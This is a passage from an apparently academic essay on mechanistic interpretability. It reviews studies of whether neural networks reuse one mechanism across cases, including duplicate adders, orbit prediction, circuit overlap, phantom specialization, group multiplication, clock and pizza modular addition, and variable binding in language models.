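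A network may also learn one operation twice. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to compute a + b and c + d modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. A single adder could have computed both. To find out whether the networks had learned one, the researchers froze the trained weights and searched for the smallest set that could still compute the first sum. They then removed that set and tested the remaining weights.

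With the weights for the first sum removed, an ordinary feedforward network still got 94% of the second sums right but only 20% of the first. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, got 100% of the second sums right and 2% of the first. Removing the weights for the second sum had the opposite effect. Each network had learned two nearly independent adders. Both could have used a single adder for the two sums, because the feedforward network received one pair at a time and the recurrent network could have reused the adder at different steps.

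Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the difficulty. To share an adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to the same place and send each result to the correct output. Ordinary weights have to carry information and transform it at the same time, and nothing in training encourages the network to separate these two functions. When the researchers trained networks to add or multiply numbers that arrived through the same inputs, the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers. Sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operation was the same.

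A transformer has an advantage here, because it applies the same weights at every position in a text. A mechanism that copies a name at the tenth token is also available at the hundredth. But cases that differ in other ways may not share a mechanism. Csordás and colleagues also trained transformers to follow simple written commands, and found weights that served only particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed every combination.

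Another of their experiments supports the argument from limited capacity. They trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. The last layer had the least capacity and filled up first, and new tasks then had to share its weights.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

A network can succeed at a task that has a unified theory without learning that theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. The orbits all followed Newton's law of gravitation, so a unificationist might expect the network to have learned something equivalent to it.

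The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and found five different formulas. One depended only on the mass of one body. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions gave Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaved as if it had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

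This tests what the network learns next, not how it predicts orbits. Kepler could predict planetary positions very well from ellipses, without a concept of force. A network that fitted an ellipse to each planet's past positions would have a shared mechanism for orbits but might still do badly on questions about force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence for that possibility. They first identified a flaw in the original setup, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so only roughly. They then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with added noise to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

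When a network could use 100 positions, its activations encoded the size and shape of each ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. When it could use only two, the reverse was true. The reason is that over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given only two positions needs the acceleration, and hence the force, to do better than extrapolating in a straight line, but a network given a hundred can fit a curve instead. Curve-fitting was also more accurate over long periods, so the training objective did not favor Newton's approach.

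Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the task and looked for quantities they could compute from the activations with a linear formula. This kind of test shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Even so, their results suggest that both kinds of network could have had a unified mechanism. Inferring from the unity of physics that the network computes forces would have been wrong for most of these networks, even if one mechanism does cover all the planets.

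### Changing goals and combinations of inputs

In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed that repeatedly changing the goal can alter the structure a network evolves. They used simulated evolution to design logic circuits. One goal was to determine whether x differs from y and z differs from w, and another replaced the "and" between the two comparisons with "or". With one fixed goal, the circuits usually evolved without clear modules. When the goal switched every 20 generations, they evolved a separate module for each comparison, and a small change to the wiring could adapt a circuit from one goal to the other.

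The comparisons stayed useful when the goal changed, so selection favoured circuits that kept them intact. These circuits reused the comparisons across goals, but they could still contain two copies of the comparison, one for x and y and one for z and w, much like the networks with two adders. The result suggests that a variety of tasks encourages shared mechanisms mainly when the tasks have parts in common, though it comes from evolution rather than gradient descent.

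The range of the data also matters. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) asked when a network should use separate neurons for separate variables. They assumed that activations cannot be negative and that the network keeps its total energy low, measured by squared activations and squared weights. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1.

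- If both can be −1 at once, a neuron that encodes their sum has to add 2 to stay non-negative, which costs 2² = 4 units of energy. Two separate neurons add 1 each, for a total cost of 2.
- If the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron only has to add 1, which costs 1 unit. Mixing is then cheaper.

The two designs otherwise use the same amount of energy, so the best design depends on whether the data include extreme combinations. Dorrell and colleagues derived the exact condition for simple linear networks. In nonlinear networks, removing these extreme combinations also produced much more mixing than other changes did. A neuron that encodes one variable in the same way regardless of the other's value can be used in many cases. This supports shared mechanisms, but the network can still build two copies of the next step.

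### Simple functions from separate mechanisms

Machine learning researchers often say that networks are biased toward simple solutions, and Simon and colleagues list common learning tendencies among the regularities that recur across models. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis (2018) measured one such tendency in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. They gave networks random weights and recorded which of the 2^128 possible functions of seven yes-or-no inputs each one computed. Functions with highly compressible output tables appeared repeatedly, whereas the same function would almost never appear twice if all were equally likely.

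This simplicity bias helps to explain why networks generalise, but it concerns the function from inputs to outputs. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and the probability of a function is a sum over all of them:

Pr(function) = Pr(function by a shared mechanism) + Pr(function by separate mechanisms).

Random weights could produce a simple function a thousand times as often as another function, even if 99% of the networks that compute the simple one use separate mechanisms. Researchers would have to look inside the networks to estimate that proportion. The double-addition task has a very short description, "add each pair", but the networks solved it with two adders.

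### Judging one behaviour at a time

Sober held that only knowledge of the subject can justify a prior probability for a unified hypothesis. For a large model, this means knowledge of the particular behaviour as much as of the network. Copying repeated names meets most of the conditions that favour a shared mechanism. The training text contains far too many pairs of names to store efficiently as a list, the same weights operate at every position, and many different kinds of text require the same operation. A pattern that occurs only a few dozen times may fall below its critical dataset size, so the same model could plausibly memorise it.

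The prior on a shared mechanism should be lower when cases enter the network in different forms. For example, to use one adder for numbers written as digits and numbers written as words, the network would first have to convert both into a common form. Plenty of spare capacity also lowers the prior, while moderate weight decay raises it somewhat. These adjustments should be modest for language models because most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on one or two tasks.

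The arguments for a shared mechanism also count more strongly against memorisation than against several general mechanisms. A researcher could be 95% sure that a model doesn't copy from a memorised list and still doubt that one set of heads does all the copying. In Llama-2-7b, token heads and concept heads both generalise to new text, so even unlimited training examples might not have merged them.

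## What overlapping and differing circuits show

Training conditions can make a shared mechanism more or less probable, but they don't show whether a particular network has one. Researchers can trace the circuits for two tasks and compare their parts, but recent work suggests that finding the same attention heads in both circuits doesn't reliably indicate one mechanism, and that finding different heads doesn't reliably indicate two.

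### One circuit for names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provided an early and encouraging comparison of the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 384 attention heads.

- In indirect object identification, the model completes a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to". The right answer is "Anna".
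- In the coloured objects task, the model reads a list, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then has to name the colour of the pencil.

Other researchers had already traced the circuit for the first task in a smaller model. Merullo and colleagues found that it works in much the same way in GPT-2 Medium.

1. Some heads detect that "Tom" has occurred before.
2. Inhibition heads pass on a signal to ignore the repeated name.
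3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit for colours also begins by detecting a repeat (the question mentions the pencil again) and ends with mover heads that copy a word. In the middle step, however, the mover heads receive information about which object the question concerns, rather than a signal about what to ignore. Of the 32 heads that mattered most in either task, 25 (78%) mattered in both. Two random sets of heads of the same sizes would have about two in common.

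GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours on the list, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike. If the machinery for choosing between names can also choose between colours, these heads should help once they attend to the two wrong colours. Forcing three of them to do so, along with a "negative mover" head, which makes whatever it attends to less probable, raised accuracy to 93.7% and caused no new mistakes.

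The researchers had to know the right answer to decide which colours were wrong, so the higher accuracy is not surprising in itself. The negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1% by making the wrong colours less probable. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. They raised accuracy to 81.5% on their own, mostly by affecting other heads. In the name task, they reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name. In the colour task, the mover heads likewise attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The researchers had predicted this effect from the name task.

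The 78% overlap is harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for two tasks that seem unrelated to the others: completing a date so that a war ends after it began, and naming a country's capital. Only 4 of the 18 components in the first circuit and 4 of the 16 in the second also belonged to the circuit for colours. But at least half of the components in these two circuits were MLP blocks, while the comparison between names and colours counted only attention heads. If we count only heads, the proportions are 4 of 9 and 4 of 7, so substantial overlap between heads may be fairly common even for unrelated tasks.

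The overlap also shrank in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet half of the top ten heads for names in GPT-2 XL did the same job when the model processed colours. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so different ones may rank highest for each task.

### Large components that every task needs

A component may appear in two circuits because the tasks share an algorithm, or because every task needs that component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They examined five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters each. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions.

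For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much each component contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from individual MLP neurons. They used two methods to estimate contributions, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Components | Method | Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit (mean) |
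|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The last column compares the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. With large components and EAP-IG, the two were almost equal. The circuits were stable from prompt to prompt but not specific to their tasks.

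The small number of MLP blocks explains part of this result. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 components. With EAP-IG, MLP blocks filled an average of 20 to 24 of those places, depending on the task. Any two selections of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, however different the tasks are. The Llama and Qwen circuits contained more heads, but most of the components the tasks shared were still MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks.

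An MLP block is also too large to identify a mechanism. Each block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could use entirely different neurons in a block and still count as sharing it. Overlap is evidence for a shared mechanism only if it would be less likely without one, and at this level even unrelated tasks overlap heavily. The addition circuit was a partial exception, since the large components found only in that circuit accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

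Components that serve every task could still be part of a shared mechanism. One of the three heads common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B sent between a third and a half of its attention to the digits in addition, to the truth values in Boolean logic and to the names in indirect object identification. A head that picks out the relevant words in many kinds of text would do the same computation in all of them. Li and Subramani acknowledge that such reuse may help models generalise. But a list of overlapping components doesn't show whether a component is a head like this or a block in which each task uses its own neurons.

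Within each task, different prompts involve mostly different neurons, which could result from either a patchwork of mechanisms or a single mechanism that handles varied content. If one head copies whatever name it attends to, "Anna" and "Tom" may still activate different neurons in later layers. Li and Subramani found a hint of this when they repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Ablating the features that recurred across prompts for indirect object identification did not change accuracy. They concluded that these features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

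The choice of method can change a circuit more than the choice of task. Overlap here is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap between two different tasks' EAP-IG circuits averaged 0.56 for large components, while the overlap between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task averaged 0.23. Someone comparing circuits from two studies could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism. Li and Subramani did not test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks that take several steps, so circuits in larger models might be both stable and specific.

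### Different circuits for rare and common words

Makou and colleagues studied the opposite error, inferring different mechanisms from different circuits. They kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model has to predict the target. In four conditions, all the words came from a single frequency band, a different one for each condition. In the fifth, they came from a mixture that reflected their natural frequencies. The researchers traced three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), for a total of 75 circuits.

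These circuits consist of connections between components, and the connections differed from band to band. In the largest model, only about 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all five conditions. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in every model except the smallest. Someone who looked only at the circuits might conclude that the models have special mechanisms for rare words.

To test what the differing connections did, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in the condition they came from and by 73.3 points in the others. Across the five models, the gain in the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain in the original one. A common core of connections, those found in at least three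 of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialised for different inputs but tests find no reliable evidence that they compute different things. Their explanation is redundancy. If either of two connections can carry the copied word, a search that removes connections one at a time can remove one without harm but must then keep the other. A tiny difference between prompts can determine which one it removes, so the search can find different circuits for the same mechanism. Even circuits for the same band differed a great deal. In the largest model, their average overlap was 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands.

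Coarse evaluation can hide these differences. In the largest model, the connections common to all conditions alone gave only about 12% accuracy. Also keeping every other outgoing connection from the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. A test that keeps whole components may therefore attribute accuracy to a circuit that actually depends on other connections.

### Checking that the tests can find two mechanisms

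A test that finds no specialization is informative only if it would have detected specialization that existed. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt indicated which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it had to answer from a table it had memorized during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and that answering from the table relied on MLPs.

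The tests detected the difference in all six cases. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. This control makes it unlikely that the models copy rare and common words with two mechanisms as separate as these. But it was built with a clear division, and mechanisms in an ordinary language model might be harder to separate.

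The results also leave open a small amount of specialization, such as minor adjustments for rare words. The main test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage in the original condition only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. The researchers suspect that this came from their method of disabling the rest of the network by substituting activations from corrupted prompts. When they substituted zeros instead, the advantage almost disappeared, but accuracy in the three largest models fell so low that there was little left to measure. When they substituted average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant, though in those three models it was larger, at about 5 to 7 points.

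In another test, the researchers took the activations at the end of a prompt from one band and put them into a run on a prompt from another. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. The substitution worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the activations may already contain the answer. This weakens the evidence for a shared mechanism, because two separate copying mechanisms could pass the test if both represented the answer in the same way.

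Results were similar on a second task, in which the models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Connections specific to one band gave 94% to 99% of their benefit on other bands. But both experiments used one family of models and varied only word frequency. They also treated a connection as the same wherever it operated in the text, and did not test for differences inside components. Makou and colleagues cite other work in which one head kept its general role but carried different signals for differently worded prompts, so the same components may perform different computations.

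### Predicting one case from another

Neither overlap nor difference between circuits settles whether a network uses one mechanism. A more informative test is to develop an intervention on one kind of case and predict its effect on another. If the two cases shared a mechanism, the results would be informative about each other, as in Myrvold's account of unification.

The prediction has to be specific. "Ablating these components will reduce accuracy" is a weak prediction, because ablating large components often reduces accuracy on every task. If it would come true 90% of the time with a shared mechanism and 80% without one, its success would favour a shared mechanism by a factor of only 1.125. If a more precise prediction would come true 80% of the time with a shared mechanism and 5% without one, its success would favour a shared mechanism by a factor of 16.

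Merullo and colleagues made the fairly precise prediction that their intervention would improve the model's performance, which arbitrary interference rarely does, and would make the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours. A failed prediction can be just as useful, because it can reveal separate mechanisms, such as the token and concept heads in Llama-2-7b.

A successful prediction supports a shared mechanism only for the part of the process that the intervention tests. The repair in GPT-2 Medium showed that inhibition heads can steer the mover heads away from colours as well as names, but it did not show that the unaltered model chooses colours this way. Without the repair, the inhibition heads slightly worsened performance on colours, and other heads supplied information about which object to look for. The two tasks share the detection of repeats and the final copying step, but the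 model normally chooses what to copy differently in each. The same caution applies to the arithmetic neurons that work across symbols, words and code, because they operate late in the calculation.

Redundancy can make a prediction fail even when the mechanism is shared. Makou and colleagues describe earlier findings that backup heads contribute more when researchers ablate an important head. If a backup takes over for place names but not for people's names, ablating the main head may affect only people's names, even though it normally copies both. Researchers can check for this by ablating the backups as well, or by altering what the main head copies instead of removing its output.

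A good test also includes a case in which the intervention should have no effect. Suppose researchers find that changing one head makes a model copy the wrong person's name, and they predict that the same change will make it copy the wrong place name but won't affect its arithmetic. If both predictions hold, general damage to the network is a poor explanation. If arithmetic gets worse too, the head may still do the same job for both kinds of name, but the experiment gives less reason to think so.

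## Unifying explanations tested against their rivals

Researchers have sometimes proposed rival explanations of the same networks and compared how well each predicts what those networks do. Three such disputes involve a unifying explanation. They concern multiplication in mathematical groups, modular addition, and how language models remember which words in a text belong together.

### Three accounts of combining rearrangements

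A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. Combining with one particular element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The six ways of rearranging three cards form a group, where x⋆y means doing y and then x. Researchers train a network with one hidden layer to output x⋆y when given x and y.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that such networks use matrices from irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements, and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. If we put the three cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement becomes a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which we can write as a 2 × 2 matrix. The proposed algorithm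 has three steps.

1. Convert x and y into their matrices.
2. Multiply these to get the matrix of x⋆y.
3. For each possible answer z, multiply by the matrix that undoes z and add up the diagonal entries of the result. The total is the score of z.

If z is correct, the result leaves the triangle unchanged and the score is 2. If z is wrong, the result is either a reflection, which scores 0, or a rotation by a third of a turn, which scores −1. The rotation algorithm for modular addition uses the same method.

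Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded that it doesn't multiply matrices. A coset is the set formed by combining one fixed element with every member of a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the rearrangements that move card 1 to place 2 form a coset. On this account, each neuron is inactive when x⋆y belongs to a certain coset. When active, it lowers the scores of the answers in that coset relative to the others.

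If the correct answer leaves every card in place, the neurons for "card 1 to place 2", "card 1 to place 3" and the four other moves are active. An answer that swaps two cards belongs to two of these neurons' cosets, and an answer that moves all three cards belongs to three. If each active neuron subtracts one point from every answer in its coset, the correct answer scores 0 and the wrong answers score −2 or −3.

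Each of these scores is 2 lower than in the matrix account. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the probabilities. In this idealised case, the two accounts therefore predict identical outputs for every input, and only evidence from inside the network can distinguish them.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third account. They noticed that the networks' learned representations permute a small set of directions, just as rearranging the cards permutes the corners of the triangle. Suppose each corner has a height, such as 0.87, 0 or −0.87. For each pair of corners P and Q, a neuron does the following.

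1. Find the corner that x would carry to P, and take its height.
2. Find the corner to which y carries Q, and subtract its height.
3. Output the difference if it is positive, and zero otherwise.
4. In proportion to that output, lower the scores of the answers that carry Q to P and raise the others half as much.

If x⋆y carries Q to P, steps 1 and 2 find the same corner, so the heights cancel and the neuron is inactive. Stander and colleagues observed this pattern. Because the weights come from a representation, they also show the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues observed. With these heights, the correct answer scores 1.73 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.43.

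### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove how accurate a network must be. The proof has four steps.

1. Build an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the correct answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
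4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds the limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

If the margin is 5 and the limit is 3, the real network must be correct. If the limit is 6, the network may still be correct, but the proof doesn't count that pair. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the idealised network would differ so much from the real one that the limits would be high.

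Testing every pair would also establish the exact accuracy, without any explanation. The explanation is therefore useful only if it gives a similar result with less work, which is why these are called compact proofs. On the third account, the idealised margin is the same for every pair, so step 2 needs only one calculation. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to test every pair. Its running time grows with the square of the number of elements in the group, while the time for exhaustive testing grows with the cube.

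The main experiment used the 120 rearrangements of five objects, which give 14,400 pairs of inputs. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starts.

| Method | Networks | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every pair | All 100 | 100% |
| Coset account | All 100 | 0% |
| Third account | All 100 | 50.4% |
| Third account | The 55 that fit it | 91.7% |

The third account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. Another 45 did not fit the account, so the proof guaranteed nothing about them. Some of these had neurons that did not all use the same set of heights, and others lacked the neurons for some pairs of corners. The account did not fit 48% of the networks for rearrangements of four objects and 78% of those for a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects. It is well supported for about half of the networks in the main experiment, but nobody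 has fully explained how the others produce their answers.

The coset account's guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the account does not specify how strongly a neuron responds when x⋆y is outside its coset. Wu and colleagues therefore had to assume the worst case in their proof, and they concede that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They found both the coset pattern and the representation pattern in all the networks they examined.

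Interventions had not settled the dispute either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add modulo 53. The coset account can't be true of these networks, because 53 is prime and the group of integers modulo 53 therefore contains no smaller groups that could provide useful cosets. The results still went in the same direction as the original ones. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero in both sets of networks. The interventions therefore gave almost no reason to believe the coset account.

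### What the third account added

For the weights from one input to one neuron, the third account is logically equivalent to the two earlier observations together. But it also specifies how a neuron's output weights depend on its input weights and how different neurons work together, and the proof relies on these additional claims.

The third account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. Networks that combine rearrangements of five objects learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set of directions for the common representation has five members, so it needs 5² = 25 neurons. The other needs ten directions, or 100 neurons. Ranking the group's seven irreducible representations by the size of this set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. This is an example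 of what Whewell called consilience, though a modest one because there are only seven representations to rank.

Researchers now have a theoretical reason to expect part of this structure in other groups. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that for any group, training almost surely drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. They also derived a relation between input and output weights like the one Wu and colleagues had observed. Their theorem applies to simplified training of networks that square each neuron's input instead of replacing negative values with zero. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds a similar connection to the third account in its own analysis. But there is still no general theory of which representations a network will learn. According to *Math for AI safety*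 (2026), these vary with the random initialization, and researchers discover them only after training.

An undated blog post, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, describes a separate test on two groups of 104 elements. The author tried to read from each network's activations which coset the answer belonged to. This often worked perfectly, but the representations the network had learned were enough to explain the success. The result counts against a separate coset mechanism, although a network doesn't necessarily use all the information in its activations. The author did not consider the dispute settled. The clearest difference was that the transformers took about twice as long to learn one group as the other, which neither account predicts.

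Cosets may still be the right description for a different task. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) examines networks that track a running product in a 60-element group over a long sequence. In one test, two histories that ended in the same coset of a three-element subgroup led to the same later outputs at least 99.5% of the time, compared with at most 1.2% for histories that ended in different cosets. Knowing which of the 20 cosets the running product was in was therefore enough to predict these outputs.

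### Clocks, pizzas and a common description

Researchers have also disagreed about whether different networks use the same algorithm for modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) calls the rotation algorithm the "clock" and argues that some networks use a different one, the "pizza". Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, like hours on a dial. The clock adds the angles of the two numbers, while the pizza finds the midpoint between their positions. The table shows four sums on a 12-hour dial with a radius of 1.

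| Numbers | Sum modulo 12 | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 120° | 60° | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 120° | 60° | 0.50 |
| 6 and 10 | 4 | 120° | 240° | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | 4 | 120° | none | 0 |

Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza. A network can treat the two ends of the line alike by taking absolute values, whereas the clock has to multiply. The pizza is weak on opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. The network therefore needs additional circles with the numbers in a different order.

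Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers with ordinary attention learned the Clock algorithm, while those with fixed, uniform attention learned the Pizza algorithm. Some networks contained both. These results were an influential counterexample to universality across networks.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied that both were versions of a single abstract algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number form a coset.

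A prime modulus such as 67 has no such cosets, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate ones. Suppose a neuron's response follows a wave that completes 11 cycles between 0 and 67. The neuron responds almost equally to numbers that are 6 apart, because a step of 6 moves the wave through 66/67 of a cycle. It is active on a run of such numbers, such as 20, 26 and 32. A network can find the answer by combining several frequencies, each with its own runs.

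This description is less stringent than either the clock or the pizza. By definition, an approximate coset can extend from one step to n steps in each direction, where n is the modulus, so it can contain every number. McCracken and colleagues also proved that any first-layer neuron whose weights follow their wave model is active only on an approximate coset, so researchers who know that the weights follow the model learn nothing more from the description. The description would still exclude a network whose neurons each responded to an arbitrary list of numbers.

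Other parts of the proposal are easier to test. McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the neurons of many networks, and accuracy often survived when they replaced the neurons with the fitted waves. They also proved that m random frequencies are enough if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where ρ is the desired probability of success and δ is the required lead over every wrong answer, as a fraction of the highest possible score. For even odds of a lead of one tenth, a modulus of 113 needs four frequencies and a modulus of 1,130 needs six. The trained networks did show this slow, logarithmic growth. But the proof assumes only waves with random frequencies, so its success supports the waves and says little about the comparison with cosets. Better evidence for that comparison comes from networks trained on addition modulo 66, which preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets.

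Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence that clocks and pizzas share a mechanism. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they took one trained clock and one trained pizza from the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, they examined all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency together. Both networks arranged the pairs of numbers in a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. A related abstract by the same group, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, reports that clock-like operations appear in later layers of both kinds of network.

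A third kind of network, which received the two numbers through separate inputs, arranged the pairs on a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The torus needed four dimensions, each with about a quarter of the variation. The abstract algorithm covers both the torus and the disc, so two networks can fit it and still arrange the numbers differently. Researchers could identify the shared mechanism only once they examined the arrangement itself.

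McCracken and colleagues suggest that networks also use exact or approximate cosets for other groups, including rearrangements. The common name hides a larger difference here. Wu and colleagues point out that networks that combine rearrangements need a neuron for every pair of directions, whereas modular addition needs only a single series of neurons for each frequency. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a stricter test for such claims. It counts two interpretations as equivalent only if all their possible implementations are equivalent, so sharing one broad template would not be enough.

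### Three ways to remember who loves pie

The disputes about groups and modular addition were over whether one account could cover different findings or networks. The dispute about binding more directly concerns the shared-structure assumption. Suppose a language model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and must say what Tim loves. Several earlier studies had concluded that the model finds the answer by position, locating Tim in the fourth clause and then taking the answer from that clause.

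Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, proposed that models also use two other mechanisms. A lexical mechanism looks for the item paired with the word "Tim". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model has worked out in an earlier step. To separate the three mechanisms, they used a second prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the end of this prompt into the run on the first.

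| Mechanism | What the copied activations carry | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

The copied activations might have contained the answer "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this with a second text whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied activations from their chosen layer, but it did when they copied from the next layer.

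With 20 clauses, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. There, the positional signal spread over neighbouring clauses and the other two mechanisms became more important. The pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a formula that predicts the probability of each answer by adding up the contributions of the three mechanisms. They fitted it to 70% of the results from a small Gemma model and tested it on held-out results. They scored the similarity between the predicted probabilities and the model's, with 1 meaning an exact match.

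| Prediction | Similarity to the model's probabilities |
|---|---|
| Three mechanisms, with a spread-out positional signal | 0.95 |
| Three mechanisms, with an exact position | 0.85 |
| Position only, spread out | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| The same probability for every answer | 0.50 |
| Position only, exact | 0.44 |

The comparison between 0.95 and 0.44 makes the single mechanism look worse than it is. An exact position puts all the probability on one answer, so the score drops sharply when the model's answer comes from a neighbouring clause. Allowing the position to spread raises the single mechanism's average to about 0.76. This accounts for more than half of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95, and the other mechanisms provide the rest. The full formula has 44 adjustable numbers, but it is fitted to 5,600 sets of probabilities, so Forster and Sober's concern about overfitting has little force.

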